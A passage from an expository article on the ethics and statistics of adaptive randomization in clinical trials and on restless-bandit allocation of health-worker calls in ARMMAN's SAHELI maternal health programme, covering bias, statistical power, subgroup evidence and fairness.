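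Late enrolment is therefore not always a disadvantage. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* notes that many trials enrol people on a first-come, first-served basis, which favours those with money and connections. It also reports that doctors invite minority patients far less often than others, although minority patients are about as willing to take part. In an adaptive trial, the well-connected patients who enrol first would be treated when less is known about which treatment works better. Those who enrol later would have better odds of getting the better treatment, provided that the trial still had places and the early results also applied to them. Patients who know this and are able to wait have a reason to do so, but some, such as newborns who can't get enough oxygen, need treatment immediately.

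Delayed outcomes reduce the advantage of enrolling late. If a trial enrols patients steadily for two years and each outcome takes a year to arrive, half of the patients are assigned to treatments before the first result is available. The assignment odds for the other half are based on results from patients who enrolled at least a year earlier. If outcomes are known within days, nearly everyone who enrols after the initial period of equal randomization could benefit from adaptation.

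A change in the mix of patients can make the worse treatment look better. Suppose treatment A is slightly better, but B happens to lead by 19 recoveries to 16 after 50 patients on each. The next 100 patients are less ill, perhaps because a new hospital has joined, and Thompson sampling gives B to about three-quarters of them.

| Patients | Recovered on A | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
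| Next 100 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| All 200 | 32 of 75 (43%) | 64 of 125 (51%) |

A did better among the second hundred patients, but B's overall lead grew from six points to more than eight because B got most of the patients who were likely to recover anyway. A program that doesn't adjust for this will assign even more patients to B. Comparing the treatments within each hundred and averaging the two differences, with more weight on the more informative one, would reduce B's lead to about two points.

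If the odds stayed equal throughout a trial, both treatment groups would have a similar mix of patients from each period. Adaptive designs can lose this balance, a weakness Ware warned about in 1989. Kanrar and colleagues limit their proposal to short trials in which the treatments' effects stay roughly constant. Changes over time can bias the final estimates as well as the assignments.

### Duties to present and future patients

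The ethical case for adaptation starts from a doctor's duty to give each patient the treatment most likely to help. In *Play-the-winner rule and adaptive designs of clinical trials*, Wang and Pullman (2000) argue that ordinary randomization is ethically infeasible in desperate medical situations and that adaptive designs are morally required. They also show that a design based on bandit models loses fewer successes in total than simple randomization.

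Randomization seems compatible with this duty as long as no one knows which treatment is better, a condition ethicists call equipoise. But people disagree about whose uncertainty counts. If the individual doctor's uncertainty is what counts, early results can end equipoise quickly. In the example trial of 400 patients, the probability that B was better had already reached 92% after 100 patients. Ware cites Freedman's 1987 argument that a lack of consensus among medical experts is enough to justify continuing a trial, even if the doctors in it are no longer neutral. If Freedman is right, assigning patients with equal odds can remain ethical long after the first interim results, and adaptation may be permissible but is not required.

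The case for adaptation also assumes that the odds of getting each treatment should change with the evidence. One objection is that there is no reason to abandon equal odds until the evidence ends equipoise, and that after that nobody should get the worse treatment. Ware reports that some statisticians see adaptive schemes as an insufficient response to evidence that treatments differ. He preferred his own abrupt switch partly because it avoided a long period in which an occasional infant would be assigned to the apparently inferior treatment.

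Evidence is a matter of degree, so this objection is wrong to the extent that it relies on evidence being all or nothing. A 92% probability that B is better leaves real doubt, but a program can reduce the expected harm while that doubt lasts. In the example trial, B's estimated success rate is about 13 percentage points higher than A's, after allowing for the uncertainty of small samples. Compared with giving everyone B, equal odds would lose an expected 6.7 successes per 100 patients, and Thompson sampling would lose about 1.1. The eight patients in each hundred who still get A under Thompson sampling have no better reason to accept it than the 50 who would get it under equal odds, but there are far fewer of them.

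A trial's results also affect patients outside it. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 654 patients comparing treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. Thompson sampling produced 220 successes on average, 24 more than the 196 produced by assigning patients to each treatment with equal odds. If the result determines the treatment of 10,000 future patients, each percentage point by which adaptation lowers the chance of identifying the better treatment means ten fewer successes among them on average, so a drop of 2.4 points would cancel the gain. For a rare disease with only 500 future patients, the chance would have to fall by 48 points. This is a reason to adapt more when few people will need the evidence, but applying this reasoning to small groups of patients would leave them with even less evidence about what works for them.

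Proschan and Evans (2020), whom Robertson and colleagues quote, called response-adaptive randomization "a noble attempt" to get better treatments to patients but concluded that it "causes numerous problems that more than offset any potential benefits". They mentioned its "inauspicious debut" in the Michigan ECMO trial and argued that it rules out most standard methods of analysis.

Robertson and colleagues respond that the ECMO trial used only one of many possible rules, and that critics often generalize from a single type. A 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine used the same urn rule but started with a period designed to ensure that the control group would not be too small. Standard analyses also remain valid for many adaptive designs if the trial is large enough, and some designs lose no statistical power. These are reasons not to reject all adaptive designs, but they are less reassuring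 about Thompson sampling in a small trial, where both the benefit to patients and the risk of a serious imbalance are greatest. Robertson and colleagues take no position for or against adaptive randomization in general.

A different defence is that adaptation can be fairer to participants. *Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?* (Picard, 2023) lists four things a fair experimenter might value: good outcomes for participants, a simple and transparent rule, equal opportunity to receive the treatment, and little collection of personal data. In this model, standard and adaptive trials are each the best choice for an experimenter with certain extreme preferences among these values. An adaptive trial that uses patients' characteristics can come closer to giving each person the treatment that suits them. A standard trial works like a lottery with a single draw, so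 participants can easily understand it and all have the same chance of receiving the treatment.

Picard takes adaptive trials seriously partly because of public acceptance. She cites a Dutch survey in which about a third of voters were at least somewhat concerned that experiments are unfair because they treat people unequally for a time. Adaptation could reduce this concern by shortening the time people spend on a worse option, or increase it by making the odds of assignment unequal and harder to explain. Picard would allow the odds to differ only on grounds that people consider acceptable, which would exclude race or disability. In the example of city and rural hospitals, the date of enrolment, which may seem harmless by that standard, stood in for where patients lived. Picard recommends considering designs between the two extremes, such as a trial that adapts but limits how far the odds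 can move.

### Whether the number on the worse treatment can stay bounded

An ideal adaptive trial would stop assigning the worse treatment once it had learned enough, so that only a limited number of patients ever got it, however long the trial ran. Kundu, Dey and Biswas (2026), in *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure to Inferior Treatments*, proved in November 2026 that no fixed, smooth rule for randomizing patients can achieve this. Their main example for two treatments is

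chance of treatment 0 = Φ(difference between the average outcomes so far / c)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability, and c sets how strongly the odds depend on the difference.

Under this rule, neither treatment can drop out permanently. If one did, its average would stop changing, its chance would settle above zero, and another patient would eventually get it. Both averages therefore approach the true ones, and the share of patients on the worse treatment approaches Φ(−Δ/c), where Δ is the true difference. If Δ is 0.9 standard deviations and c is 1, this share is 18%, or about 1,840 patients out of 10,000. In simulated trials of 400 patients, the average share was already 17.5%. A smaller c reduces the share but never to zero. The number of patients on the worse treatment grows in proportion to the size of the trial under this rule and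 any other that keeps that treatment's chance from falling to zero, including one with a minimum assignment probability.

Kundu and colleagues showed in 2025 that if a trial always assigns the treatment with the higher average so far, the smaller of its two groups stays finite however long the trial runs. But after an unlucky start under this greedy rule, the smaller group may be the one on the better treatment. The rule also involves no randomness, so assignments are predictable, and doctors could change whom they enrol and when, even without meaning to. In the Boston ECMO trial, the investigators were not told at first that randomization had ended, but they soon noticed that every infant was getting ECMO.

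Kundu and colleagues also studied randomized rules in which c shrinks as the trial proceeds. If c shrinks fast enough, the number of patients on the worse treatment can stay finite, but only in trials where the better treatment takes the lead and keeps it. If c shrinks too fast, the program may settle on the worse treatment.

Adding a little forced exploration removes that danger. Suppose patient number n is assigned by coin toss with probability 1/√n and by the shrinking rule otherwise. The program then identifies the better treatment with certainty in the long run, and about √N of N patients get the worse one, or about 100 out of 10,000. This number grows without limit as the trial gets larger, though it becomes a smaller share of all patients. As in the earlier pooling example, patients must keep receiving the worse treatment for the trial to keep producing evidence about it.

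The number of patients who receive the worse treatment also depends on how many groups have their own odds. A single group of 10,000 patients following the √N schedule would have about 100 on the worse treatment, or 1%. If the trial instead divided them into ten equal groups with separate odds, each would have about 32, or 316 in total. A group of only 100 patients would have about ten, or 10%. These long-run formulas are only a rough guide for small groups, but they imply that when each group has its own odds, exploration is more likely to put a patient on the worse treatment in a small group than in a large one.

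## What adaptive assignment does to the evidence about each group

When a program keeps a patient off the worse treatment, it records one fewer outcome for that treatment. A large group will usually still have enough outcomes to compare the two treatments, but a small group may end up with too few patients on one of them.

If outcomes vary equally on both treatments, the uncertainty of the estimated difference depends on the number of patients, n, and the share, p, who get the first treatment:

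variance of the estimated difference = σ² / (n × p × (1 − p))

Here σ² is the variance of individual outcomes. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split, 0.16 for 80–20 and 0.09 for 90–10. An 80–20 split therefore needs about 1.6 times as many patients as an even split for the same precision, a 90–10 split about 2.8 times as many, and a 99–1 split 25 times as many. The table gives the margin of error on the difference between treatments when about half of patients succeed on each.

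| Patients in the group | Even split | 80–20 | 90–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±31 points | ±39 points | ±52 points |
| 100 | ±20 points | ±25 points | ±33 points |
| 200 | ±14 points | ±17 points | ±23 points |
| 400 | ±10 points | ±12 points | ±16 points |

A group of 100 patients split 90–10 between two treatments gives a slightly less precise comparison than a group of 40 split evenly. If a program pools all patients' data, the majority's results can cause a split this uneven in a small group long before that group's own outcomes favour either treatment.

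### Why simple averages come out too low

The obvious estimate of a treatment's success rate is the average outcome of the patients who received it. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that after adaptive assignment this average is, in expectation, too low for every treatment. With two treatments, the proof requires only that better results never make a treatment less likely to be chosen next. Greedy choice, epsilon-greedy, upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling all satisfy this condition.

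The smallest example has three patients. The first gets treatment 1, the second gets treatment 2, and the third gets whichever did better, or treatment 1 if they tie. Suppose both treatments have a true success rate of 50%, so the four possible combinations of outcomes for the first two patients are equally likely.

| First patient (treatment 1) | Second patient (treatment 2) | Third patient gets | Expected final average, treatment 1 | Expected final average, treatment 2 |
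|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Treatment 1 | 75% | 100% |
| Success | Failure | Treatment 1 | 75% | 0% |
| Failure | Success | Treatment 2 | 0% | 75% |
| Failure | Failure | Treatment 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Average of the four starts | | | 43.75% | 43.75% |

Later results correct a lucky start more often than an unlucky one. When treatment 1 starts with a success, the third patient always gets it too, which pulls its average back towards 50%. When it starts with a failure and treatment 2 succeeds, no further patient gets treatment 1, so its average stays at zero.

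Both averages are too low by the same amount here, so the estimated difference is still right on average. This may not hold in longer trials. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with an upper-confidence-bound rule, the estimate for the best option soon became accurate, but the estimates for the inferior options could stay too low, which exaggerates the best option's advantage.

The bias arises only if a treatment's own outcomes affect how many patients get it. A group that supplies a tenth of the data has little influence on assignment odds shared by all patients, so its averages are nearly unbiased. Its main problem is that too few of its members get one of the treatments. Giving the group its own odds makes the assignments respond to its members' needs but also brings the bias back.

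### Weighting outcomes by how likely they were

*Inverse-probability weighting* removes the bias by dividing each outcome by the probability that the patient would get that treatment:

estimated success rate = (1/n) × the sum of (outcome / assignment probability) over the patients who got the treatment

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, illustrate the method with a two-stage trial. The first half of the patients get either treatment with equal probability. In the second half, 90% get the treatment that is ahead. In a group of 100, the trailing treatment has about 25 early patients and 5 late ones. Each early patient counts as two people (1 divided by 0.5) and each late one as ten (1 divided by 0.1), so the 5 late patients influence the estimate as much as the 25 early ones.

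This dependence on a few patients makes the estimate noisier. It also keeps the estimate from following a normal curve, so the usual margins of error can be wrong. The problem worsens as the odds of assignment become more extreme, since a patient who received a treatment they had a 1% chance of getting counts as a hundred people.

Hadad and colleagues propose adaptive weighting, which reduces the influence of outcomes from periods when a treatment was unlikely. Multiplying each weight by the square root of the assignment probability is one way to meet their main condition. Each late patient on the trailing treatment then counts 2.2 times as much as an early one, instead of five times. The table compares the methods for a group of 100 when both treatments succeed half the time.

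| Method | Average bias in a treatment's success rate | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | −1.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0 | 9.7 points |
| Adaptive weighting | −0.7 points | 8.1 points |

In a group this small, chance causes far more error than bias does, and removing the bias completely makes the estimate less accurate overall. The better reason to use weights is to get reliable margins of error, which adaptive weighting is designed to provide. The augmented estimator refines this method by predicting each patient's outcome and applying the weights only to the prediction errors. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) gives both the basic and the augmented formulas.

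Weighting can also correct for changes in the mix of patients. In the earlier example, where later patients were less ill, treatment B appeared to lead by more than eight points because most of the healthier patients got it. Weighting by the assignment probabilities reduces that lead to one point.

All of these methods require a record of the probability of each assignment. The PEARL trial's article describes epsilon in contradictory ways, so an outside analyst couldn't work out the weights from the article alone. Weighting also can't make up for outcomes that were never observed. Hadad and colleagues note that aggressive bandit algorithms may try some arms only a limited number of times, however long they run, which makes it impossible to estimate those arms' effects reliably.

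### What a minimum assignment probability costs

The patients who get the worse treatment because of a minimum assignment probability, or floor, pay for the evidence that it preserves.

Suppose a small group enrols five patients a week and the treatments' success rates differ by ten percentage points, so an even split needs 770 patients for 80% power. The next table shows what happens if the program gives the less favoured treatment only at the floor rate. The last two columns show the number of successes the group loses by the time its comparison is complete.

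| Floor | Patients needed | Years needed | Successes lost if the favoured treatment is better | Successes lost if it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 770 | 3 | 39 | 39 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 5 | 24 | 96 |
| 10% | 2,140 | 8 | 21 | 193 |
| 5% | 4,050 | 16 | 20 | 385 |

If the program has favoured the right treatment, lowering the floor from 20% to 5% gains the group four successes in total but delays a statistically significant result by 11 years. If the program has favoured the wrong one, perhaps because it relied on the majority's results, the group loses nearly 300 successes. The calculation overstates the danger for a program that tracks the group's own outcomes, since it would probably switch treatments before the result became statistically significant. But it suggests that a very low floor is a poor choice for a group about which little is known.

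### Choosing the floor to guarantee statistical power

Designers can calculate the floor from the evidence they need rather than picking a round number. *Power Constrained Bandits* (Yao, Brunskill and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach for *micro-randomized trials*, which randomize each participant repeatedly, for example every time an app could send a message. Such a trial gets many comparisons from each person and estimates the effect of sending a message now, given the person's treatment up to that point. Testing whether the app improves health over several months requires a control group like the one in the second Oralytics trial.

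In the simplest case, where a message has the same effect every time, their formula becomes

floor = (1 − √(1 − 4D)) / 2, with D = 7.85 × σ² / (N × T × δ²)

N is the number of participants, T the number of decisions about each, and δ the effect of a message. The constant 7.85 again corresponds to 80% power. The ceiling is one minus the floor. Any bandit algorithm that stays between these limits will reach the required power if the trial is large enough and the assumptions about effects and noise hold.

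Replacing N with the size of a patient group gives the floor that group needs. If a message changes the outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation and the program makes 90 decisions about each person, a group of 200 people needs a floor of about 5%, a group of 50 about 22%, and a group of 35 about 47%. A floor of 47% leaves almost no room for adaptation, and for groups smaller than 35 no floor is high enough.

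If a message works half as well as the designers assumed, a program that keeps to the calculated floor has only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect. A floor based on the average participant can therefore be too low to detect the effect in a group that responds more weakly.

Yao and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 simulated trials based on HeartSteps, each with 20 users over 90 days. Without limits on the probabilities, the bandit algorithms fell short of 80% power. With limits, they reached about 80% or more, though for one algorithm this meant about 100 fewer steps per user per day. A fixed 50% probability gave the highest power but benefited users least. The power guarantee also depended on the analysts' model. When the model omitted one feature that influenced how well messages worked, one algorithm's power fell to about 40%.

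Designers who want adequate power for several analyses have to use the highest floor that any one analysis requires. If each patient group is analyzed separately, the floor that the smallest group needs applies to everyone, unless the program can use different floors for different groups.

### When one patient's outcome changes another's treatment

Yao and colleagues ran a separate algorithm for each user, which kept the users' records independent. In a program that pools data, one person's outcome this week can change everyone's chance of getting a message next week. Standard margins of error assume that participants are independent, so they can be too narrow for a pooled program. If early users do well by chance, everyone's later treatment may shift in the same direction, and enrolling more people doesn't average out this shared shift.

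*Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2022) tested standard 95% confidence intervals in simulated trials with 50 decisions per user and a 10% floor on the probability of each treatment option. The analysts' model, like the program's, ignored the effect of earlier treatments on later outcomes. Across 18 settings, the intervals contained the true value between 46% and 94% of the time. Coverage was lowest when the program reacted strongly to new data and the model was badly wrong. In that setting, it fell from 55% with 50 users to 46% with 500.

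The paper's corrected intervals, which add the uncertainty caused by the program's own learning, contained the true value 91% to 97% of the time. The correction requires a minimum assignment probability and a smooth policy, in which a small change in the data changes the assignment probabilities only slightly. Greedy choice and epsilon-greedy violate the second condition because they can switch abruptly from one arm to another. Analyzing one patient group alone doesn't avoid the problem, because that group's assignment probabilities still came from everyone's data.

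Abrupt switching can also make identical trials reach different results. Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024), in *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, give an example with two decisions per person. A message has no effect in the first round and reduces the outcome by a quarter of a standard deviation in the second, perhaps because people are tired of it. Chance determines which option is ahead after the first round. If epsilon is 10%, half of the trials send the message to 95% of people in the second round, and half send it to 5%. Average outcomes across the two rounds are then about 0.12 standard deviations below normal in the trials that sent it to 95%, and 0.006 below in the others.

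In theory this split remains however many people enrol, and it still appeared in simulated trials with 100,000 participants. In another of the paper's examples, where the program and the analysts used a model with the wrong functional form, one estimated treatment effect was positive in some repetitions and negative in others, and increasing the number of participants from 100,000 to a million hardly helped. A hospital sees only its own trial, so it can't tell that a repetition might have found an effect in the opposite direction.

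Smooth policies, such as the modified Thompson sampling in Oralytics, prevent this. But they keep the odds of assigning each treatment closer to even when the evidence is weak, and some explore more throughout the trial, so more patients get the worse treatment.

### How well researchers have tested these methods

*Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health and biostatistics studies published between January 2010 and October 2025. Thirty-three concerned clinical trials or dose-response settings, and only two concerned mobile health. The evidence came mainly from theory and simulation. The final analysis adjusted for adaptive assignment in 23 studies, and 12 others relied mainly on properties of the design, but no single method was standard.

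In the reviewed studies, researchers measured statistical power in 26 of the 32 where it was relevant, but bias in only 8 of 35 and how often confidence intervals contained the true value in only 5 of 12. Part of this gap may come from the review's search, which required terms related to hypothesis testing and could have missed papers about estimation. Still, designers have less evidence about whether a group's estimated benefit is accurate than about whether a trial will detect an effect.

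Adaptive assignment can greatly reduce a trial's statistical power. In one simulated trial of 116 patients in the review, a bandit rule called the Gittins index gave 88% of them the better treatment, but its power was 23.7%, compared with 90% for an even split. A fixed 88–12 split would have had a power between 55% and 60%, so the uneven split explains only part of the loss. The rest presumably came from the way the rule's assignments depended on outcomes and from the threshold used in its test.

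In another simulation, with 600 patients, an adaptive design had 85.0% power, compared with 74.2% for ordinary randomization, and gave 58% of patients the better treatment. However, the adaptive trial also used a more sophisticated analysis, so the comparison doesn't show that adaptation itself increased the power.

Newer methods reduce some of these problems. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) reports reductions of up to 50% in interval width and estimation error. It also reports large improvements for quantities that the design did not target, which could include the treatment effect in a small group. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) discusses a design that mixes adaptive assignment with randomization to obtain valid intervals, but the intervals are often wide, and the inferior treatments still get too few patients for adequate statistical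 power.

### What a subgroup analysis can detect

Even without adaptation, a trial of 400 patients provides little evidence about a group that makes up a tenth of it. With 20 of the group's 40 members on each treatment, the chance of detecting a true ten-point difference is about 10%. With a 90–10 split, it is about 7%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments were equally good. Finding no significant effect in this group is therefore the expected result whether or not the treatment works.

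A significant result would also be misleading. With 40 patients and an even split, the observed difference has to exceed 31 points to be significant. If the true difference is ten points, every significant estimate is at least three times too large or has the wrong sign. Testing many groups also produces more false positives. If a treatment has no effect in any of ten separate groups, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%.

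Finding out whether two groups respond differently is harder still, because the uncertainties of both estimates add up. If the 400 patients are 200 men and 200 women, with each group split evenly between the treatment arms, the margin of error on the difference between their treatment effects is about 20 points, twice the margin for the trial as a whole. A significant effect in men but not in women is therefore weak evidence that the treatment works better in men.

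In such a trial with 200 women, a result close to zero would still make a 20-point benefit or harm unlikely. But many of the effects that matter are much smaller. Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Bandits*, note that digital health programmes often have negligible effects overall but may have notable effects in subpopulations with conditions such as diabetes. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a ten-point difference takes about 770 patients and detecting a five-point difference takes about 3,100.

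Repeated randomization helps less with small groups than one would expect from the number of decisions. A tenth of the 72 people in the Oralytics analysis is about seven people, who supply roughly 1,000 decisions in 70 days. If the true effect of a prompt varies between people with a spread of 0.15 standard deviations, the average effect in seven people has a margin of error of at least 0.11 standard deviations as an estimate for the wider group. That minimum falls only if more people are included, however many prompts each person gets.

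Adaptive assignment can improve the evidence about each group if it is designed to learn about groups. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) describes designs that choose which subpopulation to sample next and concentrate on those with promising effects. When effects differ between groups, these designs can be much better than uniform ones at detecting that a treatment works for at least one group. Groups with unpromising early results would presumably be sampled less, leaving less evidence about them.

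*Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (2026) instead aims to identify the best treatment for each subgroup with high confidence. It points out that weighting errors by subgroup size demands more accuracy for larger subgroups. For example, a trial that limits the weighted error rate to 5% can choose the wrong treatment half the time for a group that makes up a tenth of patients, as long as it makes no errors for the other groups.

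## How health programmes allocate scarce calls and visits

A trial or an app can usually offer every patient some treatment, and the algorithm chooses which one. But a programme whose health workers can make 1,000 calls a week, and which serves many times that number of patients, has to leave most of them without a call. Home visits and expensive monitoring devices are limited in the same way. An ordinary bandit can drop an ineffective message without harming anyone. In a restless bandit, where the arms are patients, anyone the algorithm never chooses never gets a call, so fairness between arms means fairness between people.

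### Four patients and one call

A restless bandit describes each patient by a *state*, such as listening or not listening to weekly health messages. It also needs the patient's chances of moving from one state to the other, with and without a call. The bandit is "restless" because a patient's state can change even if nobody calls.

Suppose a health worker has time for one call this week. Asha is listening to the messages, but Bela, Charu and Devi are not.

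| Patient | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Chance of continuing from one week to the next, once listening | Weeks of listening gained by a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Bela | 50% | 80% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Charu | 5% | 30% | 90% | 1.67 |
| Devi | 2% | 7% | 70% | 0.16 |

A rule that helps the patient least likely to start listening again without a call would choose Devi, while a rule that maximizes next week's listening would choose Bela, whose chance of listening rises by 30 percentage points if she is called. But Bela keeps stopping and restarting whether or not she gets a call, while Charu tends to keep listening once she has restarted, so a call to Charu adds five times as much listening over the following weeks as a call to Bela.

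The last column is the *Whittle index*, named after the mathematician who proposed it in 1988. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, define it as the smallest reward for leaving a patient alone that would make the planner indifferent between calling and not calling. For patients like these, whom a call helps only while they are not listening, it works out as

index = (q − p) / (1 − s + p)

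If a patient has stopped listening, p is the chance that they start again next week without a call, and q is the chance with one. The chance that a listener continues is s. A call therefore raises the patient's chance of listening next week by q − p. A listener's chance of listening a week later is s − p higher than a non-listener's, so each later week's gain is s − p times the previous week's. The formula is the sum of these weekly gains.

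Four patients have 16 possible combinations of states, but for 7,668 patients the number of combinations has more than 2,300 digits, and finding the best plan for all of them together is computationally infeasible. The index lets the programme score each patient separately and call those with the highest scores. This is an approximation, but it comes close to the best plan in large programmes under certain conditions.

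Devi has the lowest index of the three who have stopped listening because a call does little for her, so she gets one only when nobody ahead of her needs it. She is also the worst off of the three. Without calls, she would listen in about 6% of weeks in the long run, compared with 33% for Charu and 56% for Bela.

### What the program never learns about people it never calls

Devi's low rank depends on the 7% figure. Suppose that figure was a guess because no one had ever called a patient like her, and the true chance is 60%. Her index would then be 1.81, the highest of the four. But the program doesn't call her, so it only collects evidence on how she behaves without a call. A greedy program makes the same mistake when it abandons the better of two messages after an unlucky start, but here the mistake also determines who goes without help.

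ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 4,238 of these women to estimate the effect of live calls from health workers. The records included so few live calls that the researchers had to group the women into 40 clusters and estimate one set of probabilities per cluster. A few clusters still had no usable data on calls, so the researchers filled in the missing figures with a rule of thumb.

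The program then chose women to call from only four clusters in the first week and seven in the second. A comparison group that got calls in order of enrolment included women from 20 clusters. If the designers had retrained the program only on the calls it had chosen, they would have learned nothing new about women in most clusters.

Exploration would mean giving some calls to people with low scores. If 50 of 1,000 weekly calls went to women picked at random, a group that made up 2% of the programme would get about one of them a week. Ten calls to that group would distinguish a true rate of 60% from a supposed rate of 7% nearly every time, but distinguishing 15% from 7% would take about 100 calls, or almost two years.

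In Mate and colleagues' trial, calls made in order of enrolment achieved about a sixth as much as the same number of calls chosen by the program. If random calls did as well as enrolment-order calls, making 5% of calls at random in order to explore would lose about 4% of the benefit. That figure is imprecise because the trial measured the effect of enrolment-order calls poorly. Even a harmless exploratory call also takes a call away from someone with a higher score.

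### SAHELI: more listening

Mate and colleagues' program became SAHELI, which ARMMAN began using in April 2022. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding impact of mobile health programs*, call it the first deployment of restless bandits in public health. About 90% of the mothers in ARMMAN's programme live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers call some mothers to encourage them to listen, and to correct a delivery date, time slot or phone number.

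SAHELI does not learn from one call to the next, and it makes no exploratory calls. Its designers train the model on past data and calculate two fixed indices for each of 20 clusters, which estimate the effect of calling a woman who is listening and one who is not. The program assigns a new woman to a cluster using registration details such as her age, education and income. Each week it chooses between her cluster's two indices according to whether she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.

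The 2021 field trial randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. For seven weeks, ARMMAN's staff called an average of 225 women a week in each of two groups and made no such calls in the third. The table counts a "drop" for each week in which a woman who was listening at the start of the trial did not listen. Gains by other women are subtracted from the count.

| Group | Drops over seven weeks | Drops prevented |
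|---|---|---|
| No calls | 1,944 | |
| Calls in order of enrolment | 1,843 | 101 (5%) |
| Calls chosen by the restless bandit | 1,322 | 622 (32%) |

The bandit group differed significantly from the group without calls (p = 0.044). The difference between the two groups that got calls was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.098), although Mate and colleagues count it as significant at 10%. The trial is therefore better evidence that the bandit group's calls helped than that the algorithm chose them better than a simple list would have.

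The simpler rule of calling only women who had stopped listening might also have achieved part of the gain. In the first week, every call the bandit chose went to such a woman, compared with 64% of the calls made in order of enrolment. Health workers could follow this rule without an algorithm, but the trial didn't test it.

A later trial, described in Verma and colleagues' 2026 review, tested a different way of training the model. The original method predicts the women's behaviour as accurately as possible and then plans the calls. *Decision-focused learning* instead adjusts the predictions to improve the choice of calls, even if the predictions become less accurate. With 3,000 women in each group and 300 calls a week for six weeks, the new method prevented 560 of 1,765 drops, or about 32%, and the original method only 181, or 10%. The original method did much worse than in 2021, even though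 the programme made about three times as many calls per woman. Its benefit may vary a lot between groups of women, or chance may have strongly affected one of the trials.

By 2023, about 20,000 women were enrolling each month, and SAHELI scheduled 1,000 calls a week, enough to call roughly one new woman in five. Verma and colleagues report in their review that the system had benefited more than 350,000 mothers by the time the project ended in summer 2025. At 1,000 calls a week, health workers could have called only about half that many women, so the total must include women whom the programme considered but did not select for a call.

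Verma and colleagues (2023) compared 5,000 women in the deployed programme with a similar group who got no calls. Over three months, the women in the programme had 30.5% fewer drops, a difference of 328 weeks of listening, and listened for an average of 12 seconds more. Most women in the programme probably got no call, so the effect on those who did was larger, but the change across the whole group was small.

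### Who got the calls

ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favour women with less education and lower incomes. Verma and colleagues checked whether it did by comparing the women selected for calls with everyone enrolled. Women who were illiterate or had very little formal education made up 2.8% of those enrolled but 5.5% of those selected. Women from households earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up about 30% of those enrolled and almost 40% of those selected.

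These figures measure exposure, the share of calls that each group gets. They don't show whether the calls helped women with little education as much as others. The article does report that the quarter of women who had listened least before gained the most listening time, an average of 39 seconds over three months compared with 12 seconds for all women. The policy was designed to maximize total listening, but it also favoured these women, probably because regular listeners had little to gain.

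The article has no breakdown by language, although ARMMAN records each woman's preferred language. ARMMAN deliberately doesn't collect caste or religion, which protects women's privacy and keeps the model from using either directly. But without caste data, nobody can check whether the program selects fewer women of a particular caste through related facts such as income or education.

Two rules outside the index also affect who gets a call. The program excludes women who have not listened to any message for six weeks, because many of their numbers are wrong or out of service. But a woman who shares a phone with relatives could look the same in the data, and a call might be the only way to tell the two cases apart. The other rule limits repeat calls. A first call brought back about 30% of women who had stopped listening, but a repeat call three weeks later brought back only 20%, so ARMMAN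 extended the minimum gap to 12 weeks. This makes the calls more effective and spreads them over more people.

### From listening to health

SAHELI's reward measures whether women listen to health advice, and for several years its results measured only that too, as *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) points out. A woman can listen to advice about iron tablets but be unable to get them or decide not to take them.

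Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, studied whether health workers' calls changed women's health behaviour. They randomly assigned 34,453 women, in three cohorts that enrolled in successive months, either to a group from which the decision-focused model chose whom to call or to a control group that got no such calls. Months later, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman was in asked her 23 questions. The analysis compared women who had answered a health worker's call with women in the control group whom the model would have selected and who had similar Whittle indices.

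| Answer, first two cohorts | No calls | Calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby's birth weight was 2.5 (kilograms) or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues present all three as significant improvements, but the result for iron misses the usual threshold for significance. They found no clear difference on most other questions, including how many iron and calcium tablets women took during pregnancy. With more than 20 questions, one p-value below 0.05 would be expected even if the calls had no effect. The third cohort showed no significant difference. They attribute this to the cohort's higher level of listening even without calls, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

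The birth-weight result, which was interpreted as better knowledge, may instead reflect heavier babies, a difference between the groups from the start, or chance. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew their baby's weight, and the scoring gave credit only for a weight of at least 2.5, so a mother who correctly reported a lighter baby got no credit.

The comparison also lost some of the benefit of randomization, because only the 3,469 women who answered, out of 4,495 selected for calls, were eligible for the survey. Nobody had called the control group, so the researchers could not exclude the women in it who would not have answered. Women who answer may be more likely to have their own phone or to be interested in health advice, and matching on the index doesn't remove that difference. The preliminary study surveyed all the selected women, whether or not they had answered, and found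 no conclusive effect.

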